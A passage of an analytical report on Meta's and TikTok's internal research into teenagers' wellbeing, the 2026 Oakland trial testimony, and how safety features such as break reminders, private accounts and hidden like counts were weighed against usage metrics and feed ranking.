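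One in five teenagers in the same study said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. At a federal trial in Oakland in August 2026, the states suing Meta cited a one-in-five figure, and Meta pointed to the 41% in the same document who felt positively, The Next Web reported. The document was probably this study. Both figures rely on teenagers' own reports, so if those reports can't prove that Instagram hurt the one in five, they can't prove that it helped the 41% either. The larger figure also doesn't cancel out the smaller one, because some of the teenagers who felt worse may have been hurt badly, while most of those who felt better may have benefited only slightly.

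Several larger surveys also found that girls felt more pressure about their looks. In one survey of more than 50,000 users, 34% of teenage girls felt "a lot" of pressure or "extreme" pressure to look perfect on Instagram, compared with 23% of all users. Almost half of the girls (48%) often or always compared their appearance with other people's. Meta also surveyed 30,000 Instagram users in May 2019 and again that October. Teenagers reported significantly more negative experiences than adults in 11 of the 18 problem areas.

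When the slides leaked in 2021, Meta released copies with its own annotations, which stressed the limits of the research. The author of the teenage survey later testified that the notes made it "sound like I was just guessing". Another employee understood why Meta had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard internally "to take responsibility" for bad experiences the company could do more to limit. Meta was right that the surveys didn't prove causation, and this employee seems to have accepted that, but objected to Meta treating the missing proof as a reason not to act.

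A February 2018 update from Facebook's youth team, listed by the Tech Oversight Project, shows why it is hard to tell whether Facebook caused harm. The team acknowledged that Facebook use was correlated with lower well-being but said that the effect reversed "longitudinally", which presumably means that when researchers followed the same people over time, those who used Facebook more did slightly better. If so, a survey taken at a single moment could make Facebook look harmful because unhappy people used it more. The published summary gives no figures for either result, so it is a reason for caution about the surveys but doesn't show that Facebook was good for teenagers.

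### Compulsive use

Meta's researchers preferred the term "problematic use" to "addiction". To meet one internal definition, a person had to report two things "very often" or "all the time": a lack of control or guilt over using Facebook, and harm to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity.

In 2018 researchers combined a survey of 20,000 American Facebook users with records of their activity in the previous month. They classed 3.1% as having severe problems and 55% as having mild ones, and sent the results to Zuckerberg. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries found problematic use among 12.5%. The researchers had changed the questions and added countries, so the two surveys' figures aren't directly comparable. Both surveys covered Facebook users in general, so they don't give a rate for teenagers on Instagram.

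Meta published the 3.1% as an "upper bound" on problematic use, without the 55%. In their brief, the school districts call the published statement false. That criticism is fair if problematic use includes mild problems, but less so if it means only severe ones. But Meta's figure rose to 12.5% the following year, and according to the brief, Meta never published that result.

Research on teenagers in 2019 relied more on their own descriptions. Slides from that August and September, titled "Teen Mental Health: Creatures of Habit", reported that "Teens can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to." According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, another 2019 presentation, *Instagram Teen Well-Being Study: US Topline Findings*, concluded that "addiction is common on IG" and that older teenage girls were most likely to experience it. These were the researchers'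 summaries of what teenagers told them, and "addiction" was not a clinical diagnosis. A survey of 1,000 teenagers gives a better idea of scale: 23% said they wasted too much time on Instagram, and 19% said they often or very often missed out on life because of it.

In the 2023 presentation, 56% of teenagers found their time hard to manage, but that question was about social media as a whole. Only 14% said that Instagram made the difficulty worse, a figure the court did not quote. The 14% may be a share of everyone surveyed or only of those who had difficulty, in which case it is about 8% of the total. Even 8% would be a great many people on an app as large as Instagram, but it would be wrong to blame Instagram for the whole 56%.

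That year Meta also began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In early results, 37% had low "attentiveness", meaning they used Instagram without intending to or out of habit. On another measure, "capability", 28% reported difficulty limiting their use. Neither measure was associated with how closely parents supervised their children's use. This is awkward for Meta, whose defense relies partly on tools for parents, but it doesn't prove supervision is useless. Parents may supervise a child more closely because the child is struggling, which would hide any benefit.

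Another 2023 study, which surveyed 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries, provides the survey evidence most relevant to ranking. Nearly 40% of the teenagers reported low attentiveness and 20% low capability on Instagram. Low perceived control was associated with total time, late-night use, watching one video after another, and use of notifications, Reels and Explore, Instagram's page of recommended posts. Software chooses most of what people see in Reels and Explore, so the ranking may contribute to the loss of control. But people who already struggle to put the phone down may also be more drawn to endless video.

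Meta also surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022. Among the Americans, 85% believed social media could be addictive, and 81% of clinicians said it had made patients' anxiety disorders worse. Clinicians have experience that teenage survey respondents lack, but they mostly see people who are already unwell, and the questions were about social media in general.

The 2020 staff chat that begins "IG is a drug" is weaker evidence than any of these studies. The researcher who wrote that line testified that the comments were sarcastic, according to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*. Sarcasm explains the opening line better than the rest of the chat, in which staff described the effect as "biological and psychological" and complained that Mosseri did not want to hear about dopamine.

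Meta argues in court that it can't have lied about addiction because "social media addiction" is not a recognized disorder. Neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals lists it. The judge replied that an ordinary listener might take "not addictive" to mean that Meta hadn't designed its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively to their own detriment, and left the question for trial. The lack of a diagnosis is a good reason not to treat Meta's percentages as disease rates, but it is less relevant to whether many teenagers wanted to use Instagram less and couldn't.

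### One week on Instagram

In his research as a consultant to Instagram, Arturo Béjar asked people what had happened to them instead of counting posts that broke the rules. In a 2021 survey, 13- to 15-year-olds described a single week on the app:

| Experience in one week | Share of 13- to 15-year-olds |
|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | 27% |
| Compared themselves negatively with others | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
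| Saw violent content | 12.8% |
| Saw content about self-harm | 8.4% |

A question about the past week is easier to answer than one about whether Instagram makes people unhappy, because respondents only have to remember something recent, not work out its cause. But the survey doesn't measure how much harm the experiences did, and it covers the whole app, not just the feed. Unwanted sexual advances, for example, probably came mostly through messages and comments, which would have reached teenagers regardless of how the feed was ranked. Ranking is a more likely explanation for the violent and self-harm posts, although teenagers could also have found those by searching or through friends.

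Béjar emailed Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, about the gap between these answers and the company's public figures. Meta reports "prevalence", an estimate of how many of all the views on an app go to content that breaks its rules. The two measures can differ enormously without either being wrong. Suppose that a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week and that one view in 23,000 is of a self-harm post. Prevalence is then just over 0.004%, which sounds negligible. The chance of seeing at least one such post in a week is

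1 − (1 − 1/23,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8.3%

or almost exactly what the teenagers reported. The numbers of posts and views are invented, and the calculation assumes that every teenager faces the same risk, but it shows how a tiny share of views can reach one teenager in twelve.

The other reason for the gap is that much of what hurts teenagers doesn't break any rule, so prevalence doesn't count it. A 2018 interview study of conflicts on Instagram, listed by The Tech Oversight Project, found that teenagers used the app's features to torment each other, "often without violating standards".

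In the email, Béjar told Cox that young people "were experiencing harm at extraordinarily high rates". He testified that he took his concerns to Meta's top executives because he believed a change in how the company dealt with harm "had to come from Mark himself". In 2023 he told Congress that executives, including Zuckerberg, had known about the harms and chosen not to make meaningful changes.

Béjar repeated the charge in August 2026 as the states' first witness in Oakland. *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that performance reviews and pay for staff who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said. If he is right about pay, employees had a personal reason to treat usage figures as goals even when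 a company target did not mention minutes. He also said his research had found tens of thousands of children under 13 on Instagram, and that Meta had no goals or metrics for finding them.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had responded to the concerns Béjar raised as an employee by making its products safer, according to Reuters. At the trial, Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt said there was "no dispute" that some users struggle, but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' use and lower wellbeing. That argument is about average wellbeing, so it doesn't address the survey, which counted specific events.

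Béjar has now testified against Meta in three trials. The company tried to have him barred from this one over deleted messages, but the judge refused. A skeptical reader might therefore discount his account of what executives were thinking. The survey percentages depend less on his credibility because they come from Meta's own records.

### What Instagram showed to teenagers who felt bad about their bodies

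The study most directly relevant to ranking examined the posts teenagers saw on Instagram. Reuters disclosed it in October 2025, in an article that Deccan Chronicle republished as *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then manually reviewed a sample of the posts each group of respondents had seen over three months.

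Meta's researchers counted a post as "eating disorder adjacent" if it prominently displayed certain body parts, explicitly judged body types, or concerned disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram's rules allowed such posts but banned openly promoting eating disorders.

| Share of posts seen | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | The other 926 teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" | 10.5% | 3.3% |
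| Wider group of troubling posts, including risky behavior, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

If researchers sampled the same number of posts for everyone, the 223 teenagers most likely to be hurt by posts about bodies and eating made up 19% of participants but saw about 43% of those posts.

The researchers knew what Instagram had displayed and could compare it with how the viewer felt. That is stronger evidence about the feed than a teenager's statement that Instagram makes her feel worse, which could refer to a classmate's message, the number of likes on her own photo, or hours lost to scrolling.

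They still could not tell which came first. "It is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings," they wrote, because teenagers who felt bad might have been looking for the posts. At least three explanations fit the numbers:

- Instagram showed some teenagers more of these posts, and the posts made them feel worse.
- Teenagers who already felt bad followed or searched for accounts that published such posts, and Instagram delivered what they had asked for.
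- Unhappy teenagers lingered over the posts without seeking them out. The models then predicted more engagement with similar posts and ranked them higher.

A formula that rewards predicted viewing time can produce the last pattern automatically, as with sad videos on TikTok. The ranking would then keep showing a teenager what they were unhappy about, though it would not be the original cause of the unhappiness.

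Meta could have learned more by distinguishing posts from accounts the teenagers followed from posts its software recommended. A better test would have shown fewer such posts to randomly chosen teenagers and then asked all the participants how they felt. The published account mentions neither approach. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, called its method robust and said it supported the idea that Instagram was profiling vulnerable teenagers and feeding them more harmful content. She noted that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed, not from search. That makes deliberate searching a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out teenagers choosing to follow the accounts.

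The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers were not very surprised, because Meta had designed the tools to catch rule-breaking posts and had only recently begun to build software to detect sensitive content. Demotions depend on such tools, so they could hardly protect these teenagers.

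Stone said the research showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer products. He pointed to a plan to align what teenagers see with the standards for PG-13 films, and said that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers on Instagram. These measures change what the feed contains, so they address the finding more directly than a time limit would. They may not have reduced the difference between the two groups, because an overall cut of half could still leave the most vulnerable teenagers seeing three times as much as their peers.

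### A week without Facebook

Project Mercury was Meta's attempt to measure the effects of using Facebook and Instagram. In late 2019, its researchers designed an experiment with the survey company Nielsen in which they would ask randomly chosen people to stop using both apps for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. They planned to combine surveys with records from the apps and participants' phones, and to study political polarization and news reading as well as wellbeing. The team thought its design was "of much higher quality" than outside research. Because participants would be assigned at random, a tendency of lonely people to use Facebook more could not by itself explain a difference between the groups.

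In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to slides from September 2020. The school districts' brief doesn't include the size of these declines or the number of participants.

News reports differ on whether the experiment included Instagram. In KSL's version of the Reuters story, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, participants deactivated both Facebook and Instagram. Insurance Journal's version, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), mentions only Facebook. The discrepancy arises because the brief describes a planned month-long study of both apps but reports a result for a week without Facebook. The brief describes the participants only as "people", so Project Mercury is evidence about Facebook users in general,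 and it is often cited for more than it can show about teenagers on Instagram.

The study can't isolate the effect of ranking either. Someone who leaves Facebook for a week gives up the ranked feed, along with notifications, messages, arguments in groups and photos of other people's holidays, and any of these could account for the change.

Meta ended the project after the pilot, saying the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the answers. Some people inside Meta doubted this. Nick Clegg, then its head of global public policy, asked whether the effect could really be "all due to media conditioning/perception". A researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

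Stone said in November 2025 that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed. Firstpost reported that he later said the study showed only what earlier public studies had found, that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. In his view, this revealed nothing about the actual effect of using the platform.

This objection has some merit. People know when they have given up Facebook, so participants who had read that it caused depression might expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Drug trials avoid this problem by using placebos, but a study of quitting Facebook can't. Randomization doesn't solve the problem either, because both groups may believe Facebook causes depression, but only the group that quits has a reason to report an improvement.

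But Meta knew when it designed the study that participants would know whether they had stopped using Facebook. It could have asked them beforehand how they thought Facebook affected them, and checked whether those with no bad opinion of it improved too. It could also have used the phone records to look for changes in sleep, which depend less on expectations. A suspected bias in a pilot is normally a reason to improve the main study. The brief doesn't mention any attempt at this, and the decision to end the research is harder to defend than the criticism of its method.

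US senators asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if increased use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. In December 2020, about three months after the slides, Facebook answered "No" to both. The school districts call this a lie and cite Project Mercury, but its pilot was not specifically about teenage girls. The 2018 survey is a better argument against the answer. Facebook had already matched 20,000 people's survey responses to their recorded behavior, so it clearly had the means to calculate such a correlation. Because the senators asked what Facebook could determine, "No" was misleading even if it had never done the calculation for teenage girls.

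### The research that lawyers stopped

More documents became public in October 2026, after the judge rejected Meta's claim that they were confidential legal advice. They show that the company rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) describes researchers' frustration that Meta's lawyers kept stopping such studies. The researchers asked whether the legal department would approve one that "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes".

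O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, who has compared technology companies' influence on science with the tobacco industry's, infers that the lawyers feared what the studies might find. The lawyers could have had other concerns, such as the rules on collecting health information from minors, but the researchers' question would make little sense unless the researchers thought negative results were the problem. That supports Jason Sattizahn's testimony that Meta deliberately compromised its internal research.

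According to the documents, Meta also planned to work with the National Academies of Sciences on an assessment of social media and young people's mental health, hoping to "get credit" for proposing it and to "greatly shape" its questions. If that failed, Meta considered working with another group and making sure that evaluations of product features "are excluded". A study without those evaluations could examine whether social media in general affects teenagers, but it could reveal little about the effects of ranking.

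Meta staff set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who has linked social media to a decline in young people's mental health. Qué!'s *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026) dates these discussions to 2023. The plan doesn't show that any academic took part. The psychologist Candice Odgers, a critic of Haidt's work, said that Meta had never approached her to shape her public statements. One executive apparently hoped that Andrew Gelman would write a "take-down piece", but Gelman said that nobody at the company had ever contacted him about Haidt. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, points out that Haidt's evidence may be weaker than he believes even if Meta tried to sway researchers.

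Meta's lawyers did not block all of the research. The study of 4,000 teenagers began in 2023 after senior leaders resolved a dispute with the legal department over it, and the research on body image and the feed took place during the same school year. The study of 4,000 teenagers had the working title "Meta & Youth Social Emotional Trends", or MYST. One employee objected to the acronym because it would make things "sound more interesting when/if it leaks".

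## How safety changes were judged against usage figures

To act on a finding by Meta's researchers that Instagram was hurting some teenagers, a team had to design a product change and get it through the same launch test as any new feature. Documents and testimony from the lawsuits show how Meta and TikTok applied this test to safety features.

### The launch test

A safety change typically went through these steps:

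1. A team proposes the change, often citing research on the harm it would reduce.
2. If managers agree, the team runs an A/B test.
3. Analysts compare the two groups on safety measures, such as survey answers or unwanted messages, and on core metrics, such as time spent and daily users.
4. If a core metric falls, the team has to justify the fall to senior managers, who launch the change, reject it or ask for a weaker version.

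Sometimes a forecast by the company's growth team took the place of the A/B test.

Usage can take priority over safety under this procedure even if nobody argues that it matters more. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, gave the Oakland jury one reason in August 2026. He said staff were very afraid that turning on a safety feature for everyone would cause large declines in core metrics, which several levels of leadership would then have to report upwards and explain (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). The published accounts don't describe a similar duty to explain a harm that stayed the same.

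Staff therefore had a reason to drop stronger versions of an idea before any executive had to reject them. Under one Instagram plan, the team would "disregard" versions of a safety feature with "material ecosystem regressions", meaning significant falls in growth, engagement or revenue. The plan appears in the school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, who led Instagram's safety and wellbeing work from 2020 to 2023, testified that a safety change was usually hard to make if it could noticeably affect growth or the number of daily users.

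Companies can also measure usage far more precisely than wellbeing. Suppose that 5 million people in each half of an A/B test have usage records, but only 5,000 in each half answer a survey. If about half of them open the app on a given day, and about half say they feel good, the margins of error for the difference between the groups are roughly

- usage: ±0.06 percentage points
- survey: ±2 percentage points

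A one-point rise in the share of users who feel good would look like chance, even though a fall of 0.1 points in the share who open the app would stand out clearly. A Meta employee complained that survey metrics "don't have a level playing ground with behavioral metrics like sessions".

Companies have good reason to check usage, since people may open an app less because a change broke something or annoyed them. A drop in usage also didn't always stop a launch. Instagram launched its "See more" term despite a loss of time spent. But similar reasoning led Facebook to choose the weaker demotion of posts that users would call bad for the world, and led Zuckerberg to resist a wider removal of downstream MSI.

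The table compares four safety proposals. None of them would have changed the formula that ranks the feed.

| Proposal | What it would change | Evidence of benefit | Cost to usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: break reminder on by default | Length of visits | None, because Meta did not test it | Feared but not measured |
| TikTok: 60-minute limit for teenagers | Daily use | Average use fell by 1.5 minutes | The same 1.5 minutes, or 1.4% |
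| Instagram: private accounts by default for teenagers | Who can see and contact them | Estimate of 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions a day | Forecast loss of 2.2% of daily teenage users in five years |
| Instagram and Facebook: hidden like counts | How posts look | Less comparison of likes, but no change in overall wellbeing | Time spent down 0.29%, ad revenue down 1% |

### Instagram's break reminder

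Take a Break suggests that Instagram users pause when a visit exceeds a set length, which was 20 minutes in the version Meta considered in 2021. Meta made it "opt-in", so teenagers had to find it in the settings and switch it on. Meta had found in its own research that most users did not know about such tools and were unlikely to look for them.

According to Fortune (2026), Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers, who could still have switched it off. He testified that the company considered this and refused because the trade-off with core metrics was, in Stanciuc's summary, "not desirable".

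According to the school districts' brief, the team could not even test the default on new teenage users, because leaders considered it a "one-way door". Removing such a feature after launch would look "really bad". That is a reason to be careful about a launch, but a company would normally run a small test to find out whether a launch is wise. Without a test, Meta did not learn how much the default would help or how much it would reduce usage, so its decision did not weigh a known benefit against lost usage.

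The opt-in version passed the launch test easily, for a simple reason:

total effect = share of users who switch it on × effect on each of them

Volichenko said about two in 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted Instagram's tools for limiting excessive use. If a reminder cut each of these users' time by 10%, total teenage use would fall by only 0.02%. Low adoption makes the company's loss in usage and revenue negligible, but it reduces the benefit to teenagers in the same proportion. Meta had expected more than 99% of teenagers not to use the reminder, and it had forecast no effect on time spent or revenue.

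Reported adoption rates among teenagers differ, but all are below 2%. Volichenko's team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenagers switched the reminder on and then took the break, while the brief gives an adoption rate of 0.45%. Michigan Public (2026) describes an internal document that put teenage use at 1.8% at one point. The figures probably come from different dates or count different things, such as setting the reminder versus taking the break.

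When Meta announced the feature, it gave the much more flattering figure that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. This may well be true, but only two in 1,000 teenagers set them in the first place, which a parent could not have learned from the announcement.

Mosseri testified that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". He also objected to the emphasis the states' lawyer placed on the low usage numbers, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). But adoption matters more for reminders than for most features, because they can't help people who never see them.

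Volichenko testified that leaders also declined to turn on Quiet Mode, which limits notifications, by default for younger teenagers. SBS reports this and Béjar's harsher judgment that Take a Break was "designed to fail". Volichenko said he had been told that the wellbeing team existed mainly to protect Meta in future lawsuits. That is secondhand evidence about motive, and the fear of falling metrics is enough to explain the refusal.

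Meta later accepted the principle it had rejected. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which include a default reminder after 60 minutes of use, as Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) describes. Fairplay, which campaigns for children's safety online, says Meta was also trying to reassure lawmakers that they didn't need to regulate it.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

Unlike Meta, TikTok tested its time limit and found that it barely worked. In late 2022, its Trust and Safety team proposed a "hard cap" that would stop teenagers from using the app after a certain time. The Government Relations team wanted a quick answer to politicians' criticism and preferred a limit that teenagers could turn off. TikTok launched the softer version in March 2023. After 60 minutes, it asked teenagers for a four-digit code, which they could enter to keep using the app.

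In an experiment, the prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to Kentucky's complaint. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenage use fell by more than 10%, which would have left the average at about 98 minutes. A limit that stopped every teenager at 60 minutes would have reduced the average to 60 or less, so under the alleged plan it would have led TikTok to reconsider the design.

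ABC News also reports the state's claim that TikTok judged the feature by three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was public trust in TikTok "via media coverage". An executive, Zhu Wenjia, reportedly approved the limit only on the condition that it had minimal effect on core metrics.

Other TikTok documents in the school districts' brief support the state's account. Leaders set a maximum acceptable drop in time spent for screen-time projects in general, although the public copy of the brief omits the percentage. One product document reads, "Our goal is not to reduce time spent". In a test of another tool for minors, staff listed "stay duration", the time users spend in the app, as a "guardrail metric", meaning one that a test must not harm. A feature for managing screen time therefore could not reduce that time much.

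It is less certain how much a hard cap would have improved teenagers' lives. In TikTok's focus groups, half of the teenage participants wanted a limit they couldn't ignore. Since 2021, Douyin, the Chinese version of the app, has limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to the brief, TikTok knew that Douyin's stricter controls had significantly reduced excessive use. This shows that a cap can cut use, but not that it makes children happier.

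TikTok's staff described the difference as Douyin's focus on addiction versus their own on "agency", meaning users' control over their time. Agency is a reasonable principle for 17-year-olds, but it is hard to reconcile with another internal document that describes minors as lacking the mental capacity to control their screen time. "We stand by these efforts," TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek said of the company's safety features, which include the default limit.

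### Private accounts for teenagers

Meta had estimates of both the harm and the lost usage when it was deciding whether to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. Strangers need the owner's approval to see a private account's posts. In the fall of 2019, Meta interviewed users in Los Angeles, almost all of whom thought younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended that all teenagers start with private accounts, along with limits on tags, mentions and group messages from people they weren't connected to.

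Meta asked its growth team how a switch to private accounts would affect usage. One reply was that it would "likely smash engagement". The team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Meta's research suggested that the switch would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages.

Dividing a year of those interactions by a year of lost users gives

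5.4 million × 365 / 1.5 million ≈ 1,300

If both estimates were right, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions in the first year for each monthly user it lost. The published excerpts don't show Meta making this calculation, and the launch test didn't require it.

In April 2020 leaders told the wellbeing researchers that the company would not create new defaults. According to the brief, leaders also asked them for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The researchers then wrote that limiting contact from strangers would prevent new users from forming "positive connections". This is a disadvantage, especially for teenagers who want an audience, but they could still change the default and make their accounts public. It is also hard to give the argument much weight because leaders asked for it after making the decision.

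When Meta reconsidered private accounts in August 2020, its policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended launching them immediately. Only the growth team disagreed, forecasting that the change would cause Instagram to lose 2.2% of its daily teenage users over five years. Meta did not launch the change that year, and internal explanations included "the growth impact was too high".

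One employee called a loss of 2.2% over five years "HUGE". In another internal message, an employee celebrated a ranking team, apparently Facebook's, for adding 0.1% to daily users every half-year. At that rate, a team would need 11 years to gain 2.2%, so the loss would have looked large to people working for such small gains. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of users.

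Meta launched a weaker version in 2021. It covered only new users under 16 and showed them a choice with "private" already selected, rather than making their accounts private automatically. One employee complained that the change had a "terrible impact on teen engagement" and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". The second remark is a reason to doubt how well the weaker version worked, but not to reject the estimate for the original proposal, which would have covered far more teenagers.

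Restrictions on messages from adults also had gaps. In February 2022, half of the message requests to teenagers still came from adults. Meta did not give all teenagers private accounts by default until the end of 2024.

The school districts multiply the 5.4 million by a year's delay and describe the result as 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors", which goes further than their evidence. The original figure covers all unwanted interactions by direct message, and the brief doesn't show how many came from adults rather than, say, classmates. Still, Meta had an estimate of a serious harm and a way to reduce it, and it waited because it expected to lose users.

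A Meta spokesperson said that the brief relies on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that the full record will show a decade of "real changes to protect teens", including Teen Accounts (KOAA). Teen Accounts contain the protection the researchers had recommended, but Meta introduced them five years after the interviews in Los Angeles.

### Hidden like counts

The evidence for hiding like counts was more mixed. In 2019 Meta began testing Project Daisy, which hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. Internal researchers had called like counts "a key driver of social comparison". According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy*, Meta also hoped the project would improve its reputation.

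When Meta tested hiding like counts, both teenagers and older users compared likes significantly less often, and its researchers concluded that hiding the counts made people less likely to feel worse about themselves. But a 2020 slide for Zuckerberg read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". Screenagers quotes this line from The Wall Street Journal's reporting on Haugen's files.

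These results are compatible because likes are one of many things that affect how people feel. A change could reduce one kind of unhappiness without visibly affecting a general measure, particularly one based on surveys. Meta therefore had good evidence that Daisy reduced a specific harm, but no clear evidence that it made people happier overall.

The brief cites a 1% fall in advertising revenue and a 0.29% fall in time spent, but does not specify whether the figures cover Facebook, Instagram or both. Meta shelved the feature after tests in early 2020. Zuckerberg saw "something nice" in not counting likes but was "unconvinced" that a full launch would be positive.

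The slide gave him some grounds for doubt. But wellbeing staff believed they had a stronger case for Daisy than for almost anything else they could propose. One wrote that the bar for wellbeing improvements "has been set too high to be achievable". If Meta required a visible improvement in overall wellbeing before accepting a 0.29% drop in time spent, few single features could have passed.

In 2021 Meta released hidden like counts as an option. Only 0.72% of users chose it at first, and from January 2023 to March 2025 only 3.48% of young Instagram users did. As with Take a Break, making the feature optional removed most of its downside for Meta, along with most of its benefit to users. A member of the growth team dismissed the idea, writing that Instagram was "a social comparison app" and that people should get used to it.

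### The test in ranking decisions

These four decisions concerned interruptions, contact from strangers and the display of likes, but companies also judged changes to ranking by their effect on usage. The distinction matters in the Oakland case because the US District Court for the Northern District of California limited the states' claims about harmful design to tools for restricting time spent on a platform, filters that alter people's appearance, and Instagram's multiple-accounts function. Take a Break is one of the time-restriction tools, but the feed's ranking falls outside all three categories.

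A Meta researcher who proposed going back to a chronological feed testified that she "was laughed at" the first time she brought it up. She was told it would lower engagement. In 2020 researchers reported that teenagers often complained "bitterly" about the ranked feed because it made posts from closer friends harder to find. Those complaints are good evidence of what teenagers wanted, but not of how a chronological feed would affect their wellbeing.

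Another team built a classifier to find posts likely to make people compare their appearance unfavorably with others'. Instagram could have used it to recommend fewer such posts to vulnerable teenagers. For 10% of teenagers, these posts made up 57% of Explore recommendations. According to testimony in the brief, Mosseri did not approve the project. The published excerpts don't give his reason, so this isn't clear evidence that he put usage ahead of safety.

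TikTok's discussion of filter bubbles is more explicit. After news reports about feeds full of depressing videos, someone at TikTok proposed adding "some diversity" to the feed, "but not too much, otherwise users will leave". TikTok limited how much the fix could reduce time spent, but the percentage is again missing from the public copy. It also offered a feed without personalization only in Europe, because doing so in the United States would have reduced advertising revenue.

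Meta also limited how much a ranking change could worsen safety. According to technical documentation quoted in the brief, the limit was 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. Meta's expert witness agreed that one could plausibly read this as giving teenagers too little protection.

Meta may have allowed a larger apparent decline for teenagers only because it couldn't reliably measure a smaller one. Measurements of a smaller group vary more by chance, and a group about one-sixth the size has a margin of error roughly 2.4 times as wide. But small declines can add up if they are real. If 100 successive changes each worsened a harm by the full 0.24%, all of them would pass, and the total increase would be about 27%, compared with about 11% at the general limit.

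## Whether the disclosed objectives cause the harm

A safer ranking formula is worth some lost usage only if it would leave people better off. The question is whether ranking by predicted engagement produces worse outcomes than another ranking a company could realistically use, given the same people and the same available posts.

effect of the objective = outcome under engagement ranking − outcome under the alternative

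Measuring this difference takes an experiment that assigns people to the two rankings at random.

The companies' documents show usage goals, reports of harm, and staff who knew about both, but they don't establish that the goals caused the harm. For example, Instagram might rank posts to increase sessions, and many teenagers might feel worse after using it. If they feel worse because of their classmates' holiday photos, and would see the same photos in a chronological feed, the ranking objective isn't the cause. Employees' knowledge of the harm matters a great deal for blame, but it adds little evidence about causes if they learned of it from the same surveys that reported it. Even Project Mercury, Meta's experiment on giving up Facebook, removed the whole product, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking.

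Whether engagement ranking causes harm also depends on what it is compared with. It could be worse than a feed that favors civil posts and still be better than a chronological one.

### The chronological feeds of 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed for three months. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023. Average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and the political content of the feeds changed substantially. But the researchers detected no effect on users' political attitudes or polarization. A related experiment that removed reshares from feeds also found no effect on attitudes, which counts against the view that Facebook's reshare boost divides its users.

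The chronological feeds did worse on untrustworthy content, whose share of views rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. If views on Facebook fell by 20%, as time spent did, users saw about 36% more of this content in total (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36). The result was similar for users Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. The rate of "marginally abusive" tweets in their feeds was about 8% higher than in other users' feeds, but they saw 38% fewer tweets a day and so fewer abusive ones overall.

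The rise in untrustworthy content when feeds are sorted by time doesn't show that predicting engagement keeps bad posts out. A company's normal feed also uses quality scores and demotions, and sorting by time removes most of those along with the predictions. Losing the scores and demotions may be enough to explain the rise.

Facebook's penalties were also unusually strong at the time. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticized the study because Facebook's emergency election measures were active during it. Several of those measures lowered posts' scores, which has little effect on a feed sorted by time. They would have improved the ranked feed much more than the chronological one, making ranking look better than it normally was.

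It is possible to work out how strong the measures must have been to produce the whole gap. Let R be the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed during the experiment, so that the chronological share is 1.7R. If the measures had cut the ranked share by a fraction x and left the chronological feed alone, the normal ranked share would be

R / (1 − x)

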